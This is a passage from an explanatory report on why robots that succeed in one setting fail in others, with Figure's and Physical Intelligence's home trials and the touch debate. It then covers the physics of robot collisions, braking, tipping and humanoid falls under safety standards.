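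Morrison writes that Scythe's mower had eight cameras in 2021, which had to handle deep shadow and direct sun in the same scene, something ordinary industrial cameras can't do. Ultrasonic sensors provided a second check. The mower also had to detect when mud covered a camera, because cameras were its main protection, whereas a muddy garden mower can still detect a bump.

The software also has to be quick. Morrison's target is less than a tenth of a second between sensing something and acting on it. In a tenth of a second, a mower moving at a brisk walking pace would travel about 15 centimetres before it began to brake, and blades at 4,000 revolutions a minute would turn nearly seven times. Morrison prefers live sensing and doubts that the detailed stored maps common in driverless cars help much here, because outdoor landscapes keep changing.

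Like the small mower, the big one can stop whenever its software is unsure. Morrison says this let Scythe put machines to work early, "without waiting for perfection". This is the company's account of its own product, and it includes no figures on stops or injuries. Each unnecessary stop also costs more than it does at home, because a paid worker has to walk over and restart the machine.

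## Why does a robot that works in one place fail in another?

A robot that has to finish a job can't stop every time its software is unable to interpret something reliably, as a robot mower can, because this may happen often in a new building. Some robots follow movements that an engineer programmed and others learn from examples, and each method limits a robot to its original setting in a different way.

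### Stored positions and known parts

A programmed arm moves to the positions stored in its program. If someone moves the fixture on a welding line by two centimetres, the arm still closes its gripper at the old position and misses the panel or catches it by the edge. An engineer can store the new position in a few minutes, but in a home somebody would have to do that every time a chair moved.

The program also depends on the part's weight, which limits how fast the arm can swing, and its stiffness, which limits how hard the gripper can squeeze. If a supplier replaces the steel panel with a plastic one of the same shape, the stored positions are still right, but the gripper may crush the new panel.

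Engineers can build some tolerance into a robot. For more than 40 years they have programmed arms to behave as if they had a spring and a shock absorber attached, according to Quanta Magazine's *Why Do Humanoid Robots Still Struggle With the Small Stuff?* (2026). An arm that writes on a whiteboard can be soft in the direction of the board, to keep the marker in light contact, and stiff along its surface, to keep the letters straight. But the engineer has to know which way the board faces. With the same settings on a board at right angles to the first, the arm would be stiff in the wrong direction and could crush the marker.

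Failures like these are fairly easy to diagnose, because an engineer can read the program and find the assumption that no longer holds.

### Learning from examples

A robot can instead learn a task from recordings. People usually perform the task many times by teleoperation (controlling the robot from a distance) while a computer records the camera images, the robot's joint angles and the movements that followed. Engineers then train a neural network to predict the movements from the images and angles.

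In *π0.7*, Ai, Amin and colleagues describe a recent model of this type from the start-up Physical Intelligence. It is a vision-language-action model, so it takes a written instruction as well as camera images. The model produces a short sequence of movements, the robot carries out some of them, and the cameras then supply new images for the next sequence. During training, engineers adjust the network to make the recorded movements as probable as possible, given the images and the instruction.

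If all of a robot's training recordings come from one kitchen, its network learns what to do when the worktop is white and the light comes from the left. In a darker kitchen with a lower worktop, it will still produce a movement, but its training gives no assurance that the movement will be right. Engineers can't look up which assumption failed, because nobody wrote the assumptions down.

According to *RDT2*, a 2026 conference paper about a general-purpose robot model, most systems work well only in the settings and on the hardware used to train them. MIT Technology Review took a similar view of more advanced systems in October 2026. For example, according to a summary of the article in Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), robots running Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics can do complex tasks that were in their training data but are very likely to fail at anything else.

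Small errors can also grow during a task. If the gripper ends up a centimetre to the left of anywhere a demonstrator put it, the camera image differs a little from the recorded ones. The next prediction is then slightly worse, and the arm drifts further from the recorded positions.

Long tasks suffer most because one mistake can spoil every movement after it. Suppose a task has T movements, the robot has a small chance ε of going wrong at each one, and every movement after the first mistake is also wrong. A mistake spoils about half the task on average, so the expected number of wrong movements is about εT²/2. If ε is one in 1,000, a task of 100 movements has about 5 wrong ones, and a task of 200 has about 19. If the robot recovered at once from each mistake, the figures would be 0.1 and 0.2.

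Developers therefore want recordings of mistakes as well as of attempts that go well. The training data for the model π0.7 include failed attempts. People mark the mistakes and score each attempt from 1 to 5 for quality, so the model can learn from poor attempts without copying them.

Some events are too rare to appear in most sets of recordings. Suppose a thousand different mishaps can interrupt a robot clearing a kitchen, such as a wasp on the jam or two plates stuck together, and each happens once in 10,000 attempts. About one attempt in ten will then involve at least one of them. A developer who records 5,000 attempts will probably miss about 600 of them, so the robot will face a mishap that wasn't recorded in about 6% of its attempts. Doubling the recordings only reduces this to a little under 4%.

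Engineers call these rare events the long tail. A work cell has far fewer of them, because its fence and fixture rule out most mishaps before the robot starts.

### The arithmetic of reliability

A task with many steps, such as clearing a table, is less reliable than any one of its steps. If each step succeeds 99% of the time, a 20-step task succeeds about 82% of the time. For the whole task to succeed 99% of the time, each step has to succeed about 99.95% of the time.

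Even a robot that succeeds at the whole task 99% of the time needs regular help from people. At one task a minute, it attempts 480 in an eight-hour shift and needs about five interventions, in which a person helps, corrects or rescues it.

If the robot notices every failed step and can retry it once with the same chance of success, a step fails only once in 10,000 times, and the 20-step task succeeds about 99.8% of the time. But retrying works only when the robot can detect the failure and the failure does no damage. A robot in an unfamiliar place is more likely to miss its own mistakes, because it may have no examples of what failure looks like there.

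The same arithmetic shows why videos are weak evidence. Newman (2026), in *14 Reasons Robotics is Hard*, points out that a video may show the one success in 100 attempts, in a scene arranged to avoid difficulties. Early in 2026 Figure showed its humanoid unloading and reloading a dishwasher in 61 consecutive actions over four minutes. The Decoder's *Figure AI shows robot that really puts its hip into dishwasher duty* notes that Figure gave no error rate or number of attempts. If each action succeeded 99% of the time, the robot would complete all 61 about 54% of the time. At 96%, it would complete them about once in 12 attempts, so even a robot that usually fails could produce such a video.

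### Thirty unfamiliar homes

Figure published success rates for its next model, Helix 2.5, in September 2026. Its chief executive, Brett Adcock (2026), called the ability to work in unseen places the "holy grail" of robotics when he announced the results. The company had rented 30 homes in the San Francisco Bay Area and sent its Figure 03 humanoids to tidy living rooms, fold towels and make beds.

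The robots had already learned these three tasks in other places. According to *Figure租了30套房，让机器人挨家“考核家务”*, a report by 腾讯科技, the technology desk of the Chinese company Tencent, Figure collected no data in the 30 homes and used one fixed version of the model for each task. Before each trial, staff set out the objects, and an AI model and human reviewers checked that none had appeared in the recordings of that task.

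A trial counted as a success only if the robot completed the whole task before time ran out and nobody had to step in for safety, according to 极客公园's *Figure AI 宣称找到了机器人版 scaling law，同行却说它其实根本不会泛化* (2026), a report by a Chinese technology magazine that also gives the results for each task. The last column below is calculated from those results, assuming that every towel or toy was equally difficult and that the robot dealt with 14 toys.

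| Task | Definition of success | Successes in 140 trials | Implied success per item |
|---|---|---|---|
| Making a bed | Pillows in place, duvet the right way round and flat, reaching the top third of the bed | 94 (67%) | – |
| Folding towels | All four towels folded and in the basket | 87 (62%) | About 89% per towel |
| Tidying a living room | All 13 to 15 toys in the basket | 56 (40%) | About 94% per toy |

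The robots succeeded in 237 of 420 trials (56%), with at least one success in every home. Tidying had the lowest success rate, probably because it involved the most objects, as each toy seems to have been easier to handle than each towel. To have a 99% chance of putting away all 14 toys, the robot would need to succeed with each one about 99.93% of the time.

For comparison, Figure trained a second model on the same recordings of the three tasks, with the same design and settings, but without first training it on Index, the company's large dataset of human behaviour. That model succeeded in only 9% of trials. Salvador (2026) explains in *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* that Figure held the other training conditions constant, so the improvement came from Index. This is strong evidence that recordings of people can help a robot in houses it has never entered.

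Figure's previous model, Helix 02, needed recordings from the place where it was going to work. In Figure's comparison, Helix 2.5 matched the success rate Helix 02 had reached at a single familiar site, with half as much task data, according to 爱范儿's *Figure 让机器人第一次空手进陌生人家* (2026). This suggests that unfamiliar surroundings may not be the main cause of the remaining failures, and that the robots still make too many mistakes everywhere. Testing Helix 2.5 in a home it had trained in would check this more directly.

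The robot seems to have done more than replay recorded movements. In one video, it failed to grasp the last object in a living room and tried again from a different angle, according to 智东西's *Figure新模型来了，零样本走进30个陌生家庭干家务，验证人机转换Scaling Law* (2026). But it was slow, taking more than five minutes to fold four towels.

### Disagreement about the 56%

Two people who build competing robots were unimpressed. Tony Zhao, co-founder of the home-robot company Sunday Robotics, replied that the robot had failed nearly half the time, and that useful work requires both reliability and generalisation, which means doing a task with objects or in places that were not in the training. Nikolai Ensslen, co-founder of the robot-control company Synapticon, praised Figure for publishing its numbers but took them as proof that imitating people does not generalise. In his view, a system generalises only if it works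 in a new place every time.

Sunday's robot folded laundry successfully in 778 of 785 attempts, or 99.1%, while Figure's robot folded four towels 62% of the time. The two rates aren't directly comparable because each of Sunday's attempts was a single garment, but at 99.1% per garment, a robot would fold four in a row about 96% of the time. The difference may come partly from the houses and partly from the robots.

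Ensslen's definition seems too strict. A person who makes a bed correctly in two out of three unfamiliar houses has carried over some skill, and a rise from 9% to 56% would be hard to explain if the robot had carried over none. Zhao's objection is stronger, because a household can't leave a robot that fails that often alone with its belongings. Figure itself cautions that general humanoid robotics is still unsolved, as Salvador notes.

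The homes may also have been easier than most. The writer for 极客公园 thought they looked like 30 well-lit show flats.

### Physical Intelligence and an outside benchmark

Physical Intelligence has been working on the same problem, mostly with wheeled or fixed robots that have arms. Its paper *π0.5* (2025) presents generalisation, rather than agility or dexterity, as the biggest challenge in robotics. The company tested the π0.5 model in three homes that were not in its training data, on jobs such as cleaning a kitchen and making a bed. According to an online explainer, *What the recipe buys*, the model succeeded some of the time and recovered from some of its errors, whereas earlier models would have scored close to zero.

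The company then retrained the model several times, leaving out a different type of data each time. This table shows how often the robot followed its instruction:

| Training data | Familiar settings | Unfamiliar settings |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 86% | 94% |
| Without text and images from the web | 86% | 80% |
| Without recordings from other types of robot | 74% | 67% |
| Without recordings from many other homes | 66% | 33% |

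These figures measure how well the robot followed instructions, which is easier than finishing a task, so they are not success rates. But they show that varied data helps more in unfamiliar settings than in familiar ones. Leaving out web data lowered the score by 14 points in unfamiliar settings and made no difference in familiar ones. Leaving out the recordings of stationary robots in many other homes lowered scores the most, and the drop was three times as large in unfamiliar settings as in familiar ones.

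In 2026 the company tested new tasks as well as new places. Ai and colleagues report that π0.7 followed open-ended instructions in kitchens and bedrooms that were not in its training. It also folded T-shirts on a type of robot for which it had no laundry recordings, about as well as expert operators did when they first controlled that robot by hand. The model could load a sweet potato into an air fryer, an appliance that was new to it, while a person talked it through the steps. But according to Newsroom America, MIT Technology Review wrote that it "nearly" loaded the potato.

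Customers still have to supply their own data. *Frontier Models for Every Robot* (Physical Intelligence, October 2026) announced a service that lets customers upload recordings and adapt the latest models to their own robots and jobs. Physical Intelligence says its models greatly reduce the work of adapting to a new place, but the service exists because some of that work remains.

π0.5 scored 20.5% on MolmoSpaces, a public benchmark that tests robot models in simulated indoor scenes, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Robotics & physical AI*. Multiverse Computing, which compresses AI models, reported 30.8% for a version of π0.5 that is 60% smaller. Both scores are well below the results that π0.5's developer reported for it in familiar settings. The smaller model's higher score also shows that size alone doesn't determine how well a model performs, although Multiverse may have improved it in other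 ways.

### Can simulation supply the missing examples?

A robot can practise thousands of times faster in a simulator than in the physical world, and falls do no damage. But simulators omit or simplify things like friction, soft materials and odd lighting, so a robot that succeeds in one may fail outside it. Roboticists call this difference the reality gap, according to Scientific American. The gap can also distort tests, since a model trained on real camera images may do worse in a simulator than it would in a kitchen.

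Engineers narrow the gap between simulation and reality by randomly changing the friction, weights and lighting from one run to the next. They hope the real world will resemble some of these versions.

Training in simulation has worked well for walking. Developers now train networks over many simulated runs to coordinate a humanoid's whole body, and they no longer need equations for each leg. Figure uses a controller of this type, trained partly on more than 1,000 hours of human movement, according to its *Introducing Helix 02*. Newer motors also helped because they absorb the shock of a misjudged step, which broke older motors.

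Walking is one of the easier cases, since the robot's body is always the same and the ground is usually firm. Handling objects is harder because it involves thousands of materials, each with its own friction and stiffness, and nobody knows most of those values. But even walking isn't fully solved. When Quanta Magazine asked Jonathan Hurst of Agility Robotics and Scott Kuindersma, formerly of Boston Dynamics, whether their humanoids could handle any stairs or any door, Hurst answered "Not reliably", and Kuindersma did not think the problem was completely solved.

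### Video, force and touch

Video of people is the easiest source of varied examples, because people already do housework in millions of different homes. The roboticist Ken Goldberg, quoted in Scientific American, doubts that it contains enough information, because a picture of somebody doing a task doesn't show the detailed motions, and three-dimensional movement is very hard to work out from a flat image.

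Figure's experiments are the best answer so far to Goldberg's objection. Figure's *Project Go-Big* reports that in 2025 the company trained a robot to walk through cluttered homes on commands such as "Go water the plants", using only first-person video recorded by people, with no robot demonstrations. This answered only part of the objection, because finding a route needs much less precision than gripping a handle. The Index comparison of 2026 answered more of it.

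For RDT2, people used a hand-held device to record more than 10,000 hours of household demonstrations. Because the device moves with the hand, it can record the motion directly, so nobody has to infer it from a picture.

Rodney Brooks argues in *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* that vision can't teach a robot to be dexterous, however precise the recorded motion is. Machine learning transformed speech recognition, image labelling and language, he writes, but in each case engineers had already found a good way to capture the right data. Telephone engineers, for example, had worked out which parts of a sound signal people need in order to understand speech. Touch has no such tradition, and nobody has learned to record, store and replay it.

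The human hand has about 17,000 sensors for light pressure, about 1,000 of them in each fingertip. Brooks describes an experiment by the Swedish researcher Roland Johansson in which a woman took a match from a box and lit it in seven seconds. After an anaesthetic numbed her fingertips, she dropped and fumbled the matches and took four times as long.

Readers raised several objections under the essay:

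- One mentioned Kim Stenger, who was born without a sense of touch, lives independently and has a job. Brooks replied that her dexterity is very different from other people's and would not be enough for factory work or nursing, which humanoid companies expect their robots to do.
- Another suggested that infrared, ultrasound or other sensors could replace touch. Brooks had no quarrel with this, because his target was the plan to learn from ordinary cameras alone.
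- A third pointed out that sceptics once said that machines could never master language without experience of the things words refer to. The same reader conceded that no internet-sized collection of dexterity data exists, and that errors do more harm in the physical world than in text.
- A researcher who signed himself Oliver drew the opposite lesson from the match experiment. The woman had used touch all her life, yet she found another method in about 20 seconds. His own group's robot hands handle objects robustly with no sensors at all, because their soft materials adapt to whatever they hold.

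Oliver's objection is the strongest, although he agreed with Brooks's overall conclusion. It suggests that a well-designed hand can make up for much of the missing information. The comparison with language is weaker than it looks, because text contains nearly everything people put into a written exchange, whereas a video of someone opening a jar doesn't show how hard they squeezed.

Russ Tedrake of MIT told Quanta Magazine that today's robots mainly need better control, not better hardware, because they become very capable when a person controls them remotely. He favours large-scale data collection and large models. Carolina Parada, who leads robotics at Google DeepMind, has been surprised by how far models can go by learning positions alone, but thinks that even an internet-sized amount of position data would probably not be enough.

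Kuindersma agrees that training has to include force, because video and demonstrations lack many of the signals a robot needs to control force. Moving slowly often hides this weakness. But Frank Park, who wrote a standard robotics textbook, thinks that vision-language-action models are "doomed to fail" and that learning systems should be built around force and acceleration from the start.

Figure, one of the two companies Brooks criticised by name, has since moved some way towards his position. Its Figure 03 robot has touch sensors and cameras in its palms, which the company says let it pick out single pills.

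### Brooks's ten-year estimate

Brooks's September 2025 estimate implies that no humanoid with even minimal dexterity will be profitable before late 2035. Investors are betting on an earlier date. In October 2026, Physical Intelligence had no revenue and was in talks at a valuation of about $20 billion (Dina, 2026, *Physical Intelligence in talks at $20bn with no revenue yet*). The company said that real-world applications "are not easy".

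Figure's supporters expect more data to close the gap. The company trained models on four amounts of Index data, each double the last, and the error in predicting the robot's next movement fell every time. The trend in the first three results predicted the fourth almost exactly. But the experiment includes only two success rates, 9% without Index and 56% with it. Nobody yet knows how quickly success in an unfamiliar house will rise with more data.

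If Figure halved its failure rate every year, the rate would fall from 44% to 1% in about five and a half years, by early 2032. If Figure halved it every six months, the rate would reach 1% by mid-2029. Either pace would leave time to make a profitable product before 2035. Neither is a forecast, though, and rare failures may take longer to remove than common ones.

These tasks also don't test Brooks's main point. His essay quotes the roboticist Benjie Holson, who explains that folding towels suits current robots because it needs little force, no sense of touch and only one to three centimetres of precision. Bedding and toys are similarly easy to handle. A robot could reach 99% in Figure's test and still be unable to light a match or find a key at the bottom of a bag.

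If folding and tidying count as minimal dexterity, an estimate of ten years now looks too long. The results of 2026 give much less reason to shorten that estimate for work that people do by feel, such as nursing or fitting small parts.

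## How do speed, mass and centre of gravity decide the harm a robot can do?

A robot can do a lot of damage if it runs into somebody or falls on them, but little if it drops a towel or fumbles a match. The harm from a collision or fall depends largely on the robot's speed, its mass and the height of its centre of gravity, the point at which its weight effectively acts.

Engineers usually start with kinetic energy, ½mv², where m is the mass in kilograms and v the speed in metres per second. A 35-kilogram delivery robot moving at 1.5 m/s, an ordinary walking pace, has about 39 joules, nearly eight times the 5 joules that the European standard allows a household robot mower on impact. Speed counts for more than mass because the formula squares it. Doubling the robot's mass would double its energy to 79 joules, while doubling its speed would quadruple it to 158. The robot would have to slow to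 about half a metre per second to meet the mower's limit.

Energy alone is a rough guide to harm, though. Some of the energy never enters the person's body, and the harm done by the rest depends on the robot's shape, the part of the body it hits and whether the person can move away.

### The standard model of a bump

Engineers who let robot arms work beside people use a contact model from ISO/TS 15066, a 2016 technical specification. ISO has since moved this material into ISO 10218, its main standard for industrial robots, according to The Robot Report's *ISO 10218 industrial robot safety standard receives major overhaul* (2025). A post on the Universal Robots user forum, *Reduced-speed in collaborative mode*, refers to the pressure and force limits as Annex M of the new edition.

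The calculation starts from F, the force that a part of the body may receive. The model treats that part as a spring of stiffness k, which stores F²/2k of energy when the force reaches F. The collision supplies ½μv², where v is the speed at which the robot and the person come together. The symbol μ stands for their reduced mass, which combines the robot's mass (mR) with the effective mass of the body part (mH):

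1/μ = 1/mR + 1/mH

Setting the two energies equal gives the highest permitted speed:

v = F / √(μk)

The model uses the reduced mass because a person who is free to move is pushed along by the robot. If the delivery robot hits somebody's chest, for which the specification uses an effective mass of 40 kilograms, the two end up moving together. That movement keeps about 18 of the 39 joules, and the other 21 go into the collision. The model is deliberately pessimistic about those 21 joules. As Hoffmann (2024) explains in lecture notes on humanoid robots, it assumes that the person's body absorbs all of them and the robot's own parts absorb none.

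The specification gives the chest a stiffness of 25 newtons per millimetre and allows a brief force of 280 newtons, which limits the energy the chest may absorb to about 1.6 joules. At 1.5 m/s the delivery robot would transfer 13 times that much, so it would have to slow to about 0.41 m/s to stay within the limit.

The table gives the permitted speeds for a light and a heavy machine. In the last column, the person is against a wall, so all the robot's energy goes into the chest. The allowed force is also half as large, because the robot may keep pressing.

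| Mass of the machine | Person free to move back (280 N) | Person pinned against a wall (140 N) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 kg | 0.63 m/s | 0.28 m/s |
| 200 kg | 0.31 m/s | 0.06 m/s |

When a person has room to move, a robot 20 times as heavy as another only has to halve its speed to be equally safe. Once a robot is much heavier than the person, extra mass hardly matters, because the person moves with it. Even an infinitely heavy robot could safely touch the chest at 0.28 m/s. Mass matters much more when the person is against a wall, and the heavy robot then has to move very slowly. Crash tests with robot arms also showed that blunt blows are far less dangerous when the person is free to move.

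Control Design's *Robots allowed contact with humans under new collaborative specification* compares one kind of contact to a knock and the other to squeezing a trapped hand. The limits are based partly on a University of Mainz study that measured when pain begins on 29 parts of the body in 100 people. Fraunhofer IFF (2021), a German research institute, later did similar work for Germany's accident insurers, testing more than 100 people with a pendulum for impacts and a device that pinches. Because the limits are mostly based on pain, a robot can exceed them somewhat without injuring anybody.

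Stiffness also varies around the body. The specification's values range from 10 newtons per millimetre for the abdomen to 150 for the skull, according to Inmotion's *Cobot Safety*, a reference page for engineers. At the same speed and with the same masses, the force on a skull would be nearly four times the force on an abdomen.

The robot's shape can matter more than its speed, mass or centre of gravity. DGUV (2019), a report for the German accident insurers, combines a limit on pressure with a limit on total force. For a small contact area, the permitted force rises in proportion to the area. Beyond a certain size, only the force limit applies. If the limits were 200 newtons per square centimetre and 280 newtons in total, a bolt head touching a quarter of a square centimetre could press with only 50 newtons, and the light machine in the table would have to slow from 0.63 to 0.11 m/s. Roberta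 Nelson Shea of Universal Robots once asked a safety conference to consider a weak, force-limited robot that handles a knife. A force limit meant for a smooth arm would not make that robot safe.

These limits were not made for every robot that moves among people. Prather and Keller (2025), in *A Pathway Study for Future Humanoid Standards*, a report by a study group of the engineering body IEEE, note that the specification covers robot arms on the ground, on tracks or on stable bases. It applies to contact that is part of the planned work, not to random contact with bystanders. ISO has been drafting a more general document on contact with moving machinery, *Safety of machinery* (2025).

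### What crash tests found

Researchers drive robots into dummies to learn where injury begins, as opposed to pain. In *Crash test-based assessment of injury risks for adults and children*, Paez-Granados and Billard (2022) ran a service robot into an adult dummy and a child dummy at 3.1 m/s, about the speed of a slow jog. For the child, they estimated the risk of serious injury at 14% for the head, 20% for the neck and 50% for the chest. For the adult, the main danger from the blow itself was a broken shinbone, at 33%, since a robot tall enough to hit a small child's chest may reach only an adult's shins.

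Both dummies also risked severe head injuries from falling to the ground, which the spring model leaves out. A head that drops freely from 1.6 metres lands at about 5.6 m/s, much faster than any delivery robot travels, so a push that does no harm in itself can still lead to a bad injury. This matters most for people who are unsteady on their feet.

Paez-Granados and Billard calculate that the risk of injury from the impact falls below 5% if the robot and the person meet at less than 1.5 m/s. That is the speed at which they approach each other, so a robot driving at 1.5 m/s meets the condition only if the person is standing still or walking away. If the person walks towards it at 1.2 m/s, the robot must slow to 0.3 m/s by the time they touch.

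Other tests suggest that speed matters more than mass in this range. *Safety Concerns Emerging from Robots Navigating in Crowded Pedestrian Areas* (Salvini, Paez-Granados and Billard, 2021) summarises tests in which robots weighing 80 to 200 kilograms hit child dummies at 0.55 and 1.66 m/s. The probability of even a minor injury was low. But a blow that counts as minor by head acceleration may count as serious by chest compression. Most head-injury measures come from car crashes, and a slow, heavy robot is more likely to crush somebody than to jolt them.

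Salvini and colleagues also report that injuries are "unavoidable" if a robot weighs more than 16 kilograms, so such robots should move at close to zero speed near people. If this were a general rule, it would exclude nearly every mobile robot in use, since the same paper gives their weight as 20 to 250 kilograms.

The rule is very unlikely to hold for all robots. Salvini and colleagues attribute it to *On making robots understand safety* (2012) by Haddadin, Khoury and colleagues, which proposes software that sets a safe speed from the robot's speed, shape and reflected inertia (the mass a person would feel) at the likely point of contact. If mass alone decided the harm, there would be no need to calculate a safe speed. A 16-kilogram robot moving at one centimetre per second has less than a thousandth of a joule of energy, which could hardly injure anybody unless the robot had a blade. The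 16-kilogram figure also fits badly with the dummy tests at 80 to 200 kilograms. It probably describes particular shapes and speeds in the original experiments, and nobody should use it as a weight limit for delivery robots.

### Stopping in time

The safest collision is one that doesn't happen, so many robots slow down or stop when a person comes near. The distance a robot has to keep depends on both of them. The person keeps walking while the robot reacts and brakes, and the robot keeps moving too. If vp is the person's speed, vr the robot's speed, t the robot's reaction time and a its braking rate, the smallest safe separation is:

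S = vp(t + vr/a) + vr·t + vr²/2a

The first term is the distance the person covers before the robot stops, and the other two are the distances the robot covers while reacting and while braking. Real calculations add a margin for sensor errors and for a hand reaching ahead of the body.

Good brakes shorten S, but a tall robot can't always use them. When a robot brakes, its weight shifts forward, and if it brakes hard enough the rear wheels leave the ground. Call the height of the centre of gravity h, and the horizontal distance from it to the front wheels d. Braking tips the robot forward with a turning effect of mah, and its weight holds it down with mgd, where g is the acceleration due to gravity. The wheels start to lift when the two are equal, so the limit is:

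a = g·d/h

The mass cancels out, so a heavy robot and a light one with the same proportions have the same limit. These are the results for two robots that differ only in the height of their centre of gravity. Both travel at 1.5 m/s and take 0.2 seconds to react, and a person walks towards each one at 1.6 m/s.

| | Tall robot | Low robot |
|---|---|---|
| Height of centre of gravity, h | 0.9 m | 0.3 m |
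| Distance to the tipping edge, d | 0.25 m | 0.25 m |
| Hardest braking without tipping | 2.7 m/s² | 8.2 m/s² |
| Braking distance | 0.41 m | 0.14 m |
| Separation it must keep | 1.9 m | 1.1 m |

The low robot would probably skid before it tipped, since tyres on dry pavement seldom grip well enough to brake at 8 m/s². Its real braking distance would be a few centimetres longer, and longer still in the rain. The tall robot's tyres could stop it sooner, but braking that hard would make it fall forward. To stop within the low robot's 14 centimetres without falling, it would have to travel at less than 0.9 m/s.

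Slopes make this worse. Going down a five-degree slope (about 1 in 11), the tall robot can brake at only 1.9 m/s² and needs 0.6 metres to stop. A load on a high shelf raises the centre of gravity, so a robot that passes its tests empty may tip when full.

Designers can lower the centre of gravity by putting the batteries and motors at the bottom or adding weight there, which makes the robot harder to push over. A 70-kilogram robot with the tall robot's proportions tips if somebody pushes it at a height of 1.2 metres with about 140 newtons, roughly the weight of a 15-kilogram suitcase. A heavier base increases the force needed to tip the robot, but it also gives the robot more energy in a collision. Widening the base avoids this trade-off, but then the robot may not fit through a crowd or between shelves.

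The separation rule is impractical in a crowd, because the tall robot has to slow to about 0.2 m/s when people come within half a metre. Salvini and colleagues argue that contact is unavoidable in dense crowds, and that a little may even be desirable so that the robot can move with the flow. Where contact is expected, the force limits matter more than the braking distance.

### When stopping makes a robot fall

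So far we have assumed that a stopped robot stays upright. A low wheeled robot is statically stable, meaning it stays upright even with its power off. Its protective stop, the automatic halt when a person comes too close or something breaks, therefore only has to cut the power and apply the brakes. The same advantage made robot mowers easy to make safe.

A two-legged robot is actively balanced, which means it stays up only while its motors keep correcting its posture. In a simple model, the robot is a weight on top of a thin pole. Without correction, its lean multiplies by about 2.7 every √(h/g) seconds, where h is the height of its centre of gravity and g is the acceleration due to gravity. For a centre of gravity 0.9 metres up, that is every 0.3 seconds. If the motors stop correcting when the robot is leaning by two degrees, it will be leaning by about 20 degrees less than a second later.

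The same model shows why a walking robot can't just freeze. To come to rest, it has to put a foot far enough ahead to catch its weight. This spot, called the capture point, lies v·√(h/g) in front of the centre of gravity, or about 45 centimetres at 1.5 m/s. The robot therefore needs working motors, at least one more step and a clear piece of floor at a moment when something may have gone wrong.

A robot that falls releases much more energy than one that bumps into somebody. A 70-kilogram robot with its centre of gravity at 0.9 metres can release up to mgh, or about 620 joules, nearly 16 times the kinetic energy of the delivery robot. The actual figure is lower because the robot's joints and the floor absorb some of the energy, and the centre of gravity never quite reaches the ground. The upper body gathers speed all the way down. If a robot 1.63 metres tall topples like a stiff pole, its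 head lands at about 7 m/s.

Prather and Keller put the average current humanoid at 163 centimetres and 66 kilograms. They warn that after a serious failure such a robot may trap anyone or anything underneath it, including pets, toddlers and old people. A protective stop cannot be simple for these machines, because cutting the power causes the hazard that the stop should prevent.

Existing safety rules don't fit humanoids well either. Most safety standards require that a stop create no new hazard, but a humanoid that is already moving may need extra movements to reach a stable position, and those can hurt somebody. Salvini and colleagues imagine a passer-by in an airport bumping into a humanoid, which throws its arms forward to recover its balance and hits another traveller.

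Balance is also hard to certify. For the riskiest functions of industrial robots, engineers typically have to show that dangerous failures will happen less than about once in a million hours. They can show this for a switch on a gate, because switches wear out at a fairly steady rate. A humanoid can fall even when every component works, because the floor is wet or somebody has pushed it, so the number of falls per hour depends on its surroundings. Prather and Keller think that safety engineers should assess balance more as they assess self-driving cars, by looking at how often the robot behaves safely in the conditions it will meet. They found no standard test of how well a robot keeps its balance.

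They sketch a partial answer. When a person comes near, the robot could finish its steps, put both feet on the ground and stand almost still, positioned so that it would fall away from the person if it lost power. The keep-out zone could have a radius equal to the robot's height and stretch in the direction the robot is moving. They offer this as an illustration of what a rule might require, not as a recommended standard.

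### Brooks's three metres

Brooks advises people to stay at least three metres from any full-size walking robot. He writes that he was much too close to Agility's Digit when it fell over a few years ago, and that he has not gone near a walking one since.

Besides the weight of the falling body, he worries about the energy in its legs. People walk with springy legs and store energy in their tendons from one step to the next. Current humanoids are stiff, and they use powerful motors to put a lot of energy into their legs whenever they start to lose their balance. If the robot recovers, its legs push the extra energy into the ground within a few hundred milliseconds, but if it falls, the legs still have that energy and may swing through the air and hit anyone in the way hard with a piece of metal.

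Brooks doesn't show how he arrived at three metres, but a rough calculation gives a similar figure. Suppose a humanoid walking at 1.5 m/s takes 0.2 seconds to react and another second to stop, in two or three steps. It covers about a metre. A person walking towards it at 1.6 m/s covers 1.9 metres in the same time, so they need to start about three metres apart to avoid touching. If the robot then falls forward, it reaches another 1.6 metres. Three metres is therefore a reasonable margin for somebody standing still, but on the low side for somebody walking towards the robot.

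Brooks also argues that size matters. Small humanoids feel safe, and he has stood within centimetres of half-size ones. But doubling every length multiplies the mass by eight (2³), and Brooks concludes that the robot then needs eight times as much energy to keep its balance. The larger robot may also need proportionally thicker legs, because a leg's strength depends on its cross-section, which grows only fourfold, and this would push the figure above eight.

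Brooks is right that doubling a robot's size multiplies its mass by eight, but the energy of a fall goes up 16 times, even without thicker legs. That energy is mgh, and doubling every length also doubles h. The energy of a moving leg also goes up 16 times if it accelerates at the same rate, because eight times the force acts over twice the distance. The factor is eight only if the larger robot moves no faster than the small one. For a robot 50% bigger, Brooks gives a factor of about 3.4, but a fall would release about 5.1 times as much energy.

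A half-size copy of the 70-kilogram robot would weigh just under 9 kilograms and release about 39 joules in a fall, the same energy the delivery robot has at walking pace. The difference between 39 and 620 joules supports his view that people should not judge a full-size humanoid by how they feel next to a small one. Real robots don't scale so neatly, because designers also change the materials and proportions. These factors therefore show the trend but can't replace tests on particular machines.

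### Making a fall less dangerous

Designers can make humanoids lighter. A 30-kilogram robot with its centre of gravity at 0.9 metres would release at most about 265 joules in a fall. That is less than half the figure for the 70-kilogram robot, but nearly seven times the energy of the delivery robot. A lighter robot can't lift as much, though, which matters if its job is to move boxes or help somebody out of bed.

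Padding spreads the impact over a longer distance, which lowers the force even though the energy stays the same. Absorbing 21 joules in one centimetre takes an average force of 2,100 newtons, and absorbing it in five centimetres takes 420. Soft covers also make sharp edges less harmful by increasing the area of contact. Most manufacturers have not yet adopted soft covers. Of the humanoids that Prather and Keller looked at, only those from 1X and Clone did not have hard shells of metal, carbon fibre or plastic. Padding also doesn't prevent the other main injury, which happens when the robot knocks somebody over and their head hits the floor.

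A robot can also do less harm by controlling how it falls. If it crouches until its centre of gravity is half a metre high before it falls, the energy drops from 620 to about 340 joules. Prather and Keller suggest testing whether a robot that has been pushed can fall in a chosen direction, away from anyone nearby. This is promising where one trained worker stands beside the robot. But in a busy shop there may be people on every side, and a robot that has lost power can't choose which way it falls.

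Brooks predicts that within about 15 years most machines that people call humanoids will have wheels for feet. He has a commercial interest in this, since his company makes wheeled robots, but a robot on a wide enough wheeled base does stay upright when the power fails. It still can't climb stairs, and a tall one still has to stay within the limit on braking. Brooks expects two wheels at first, though, and a robot on two wheels side by side has to balance actively, so it falls when the power fails, much as a walking robot does.

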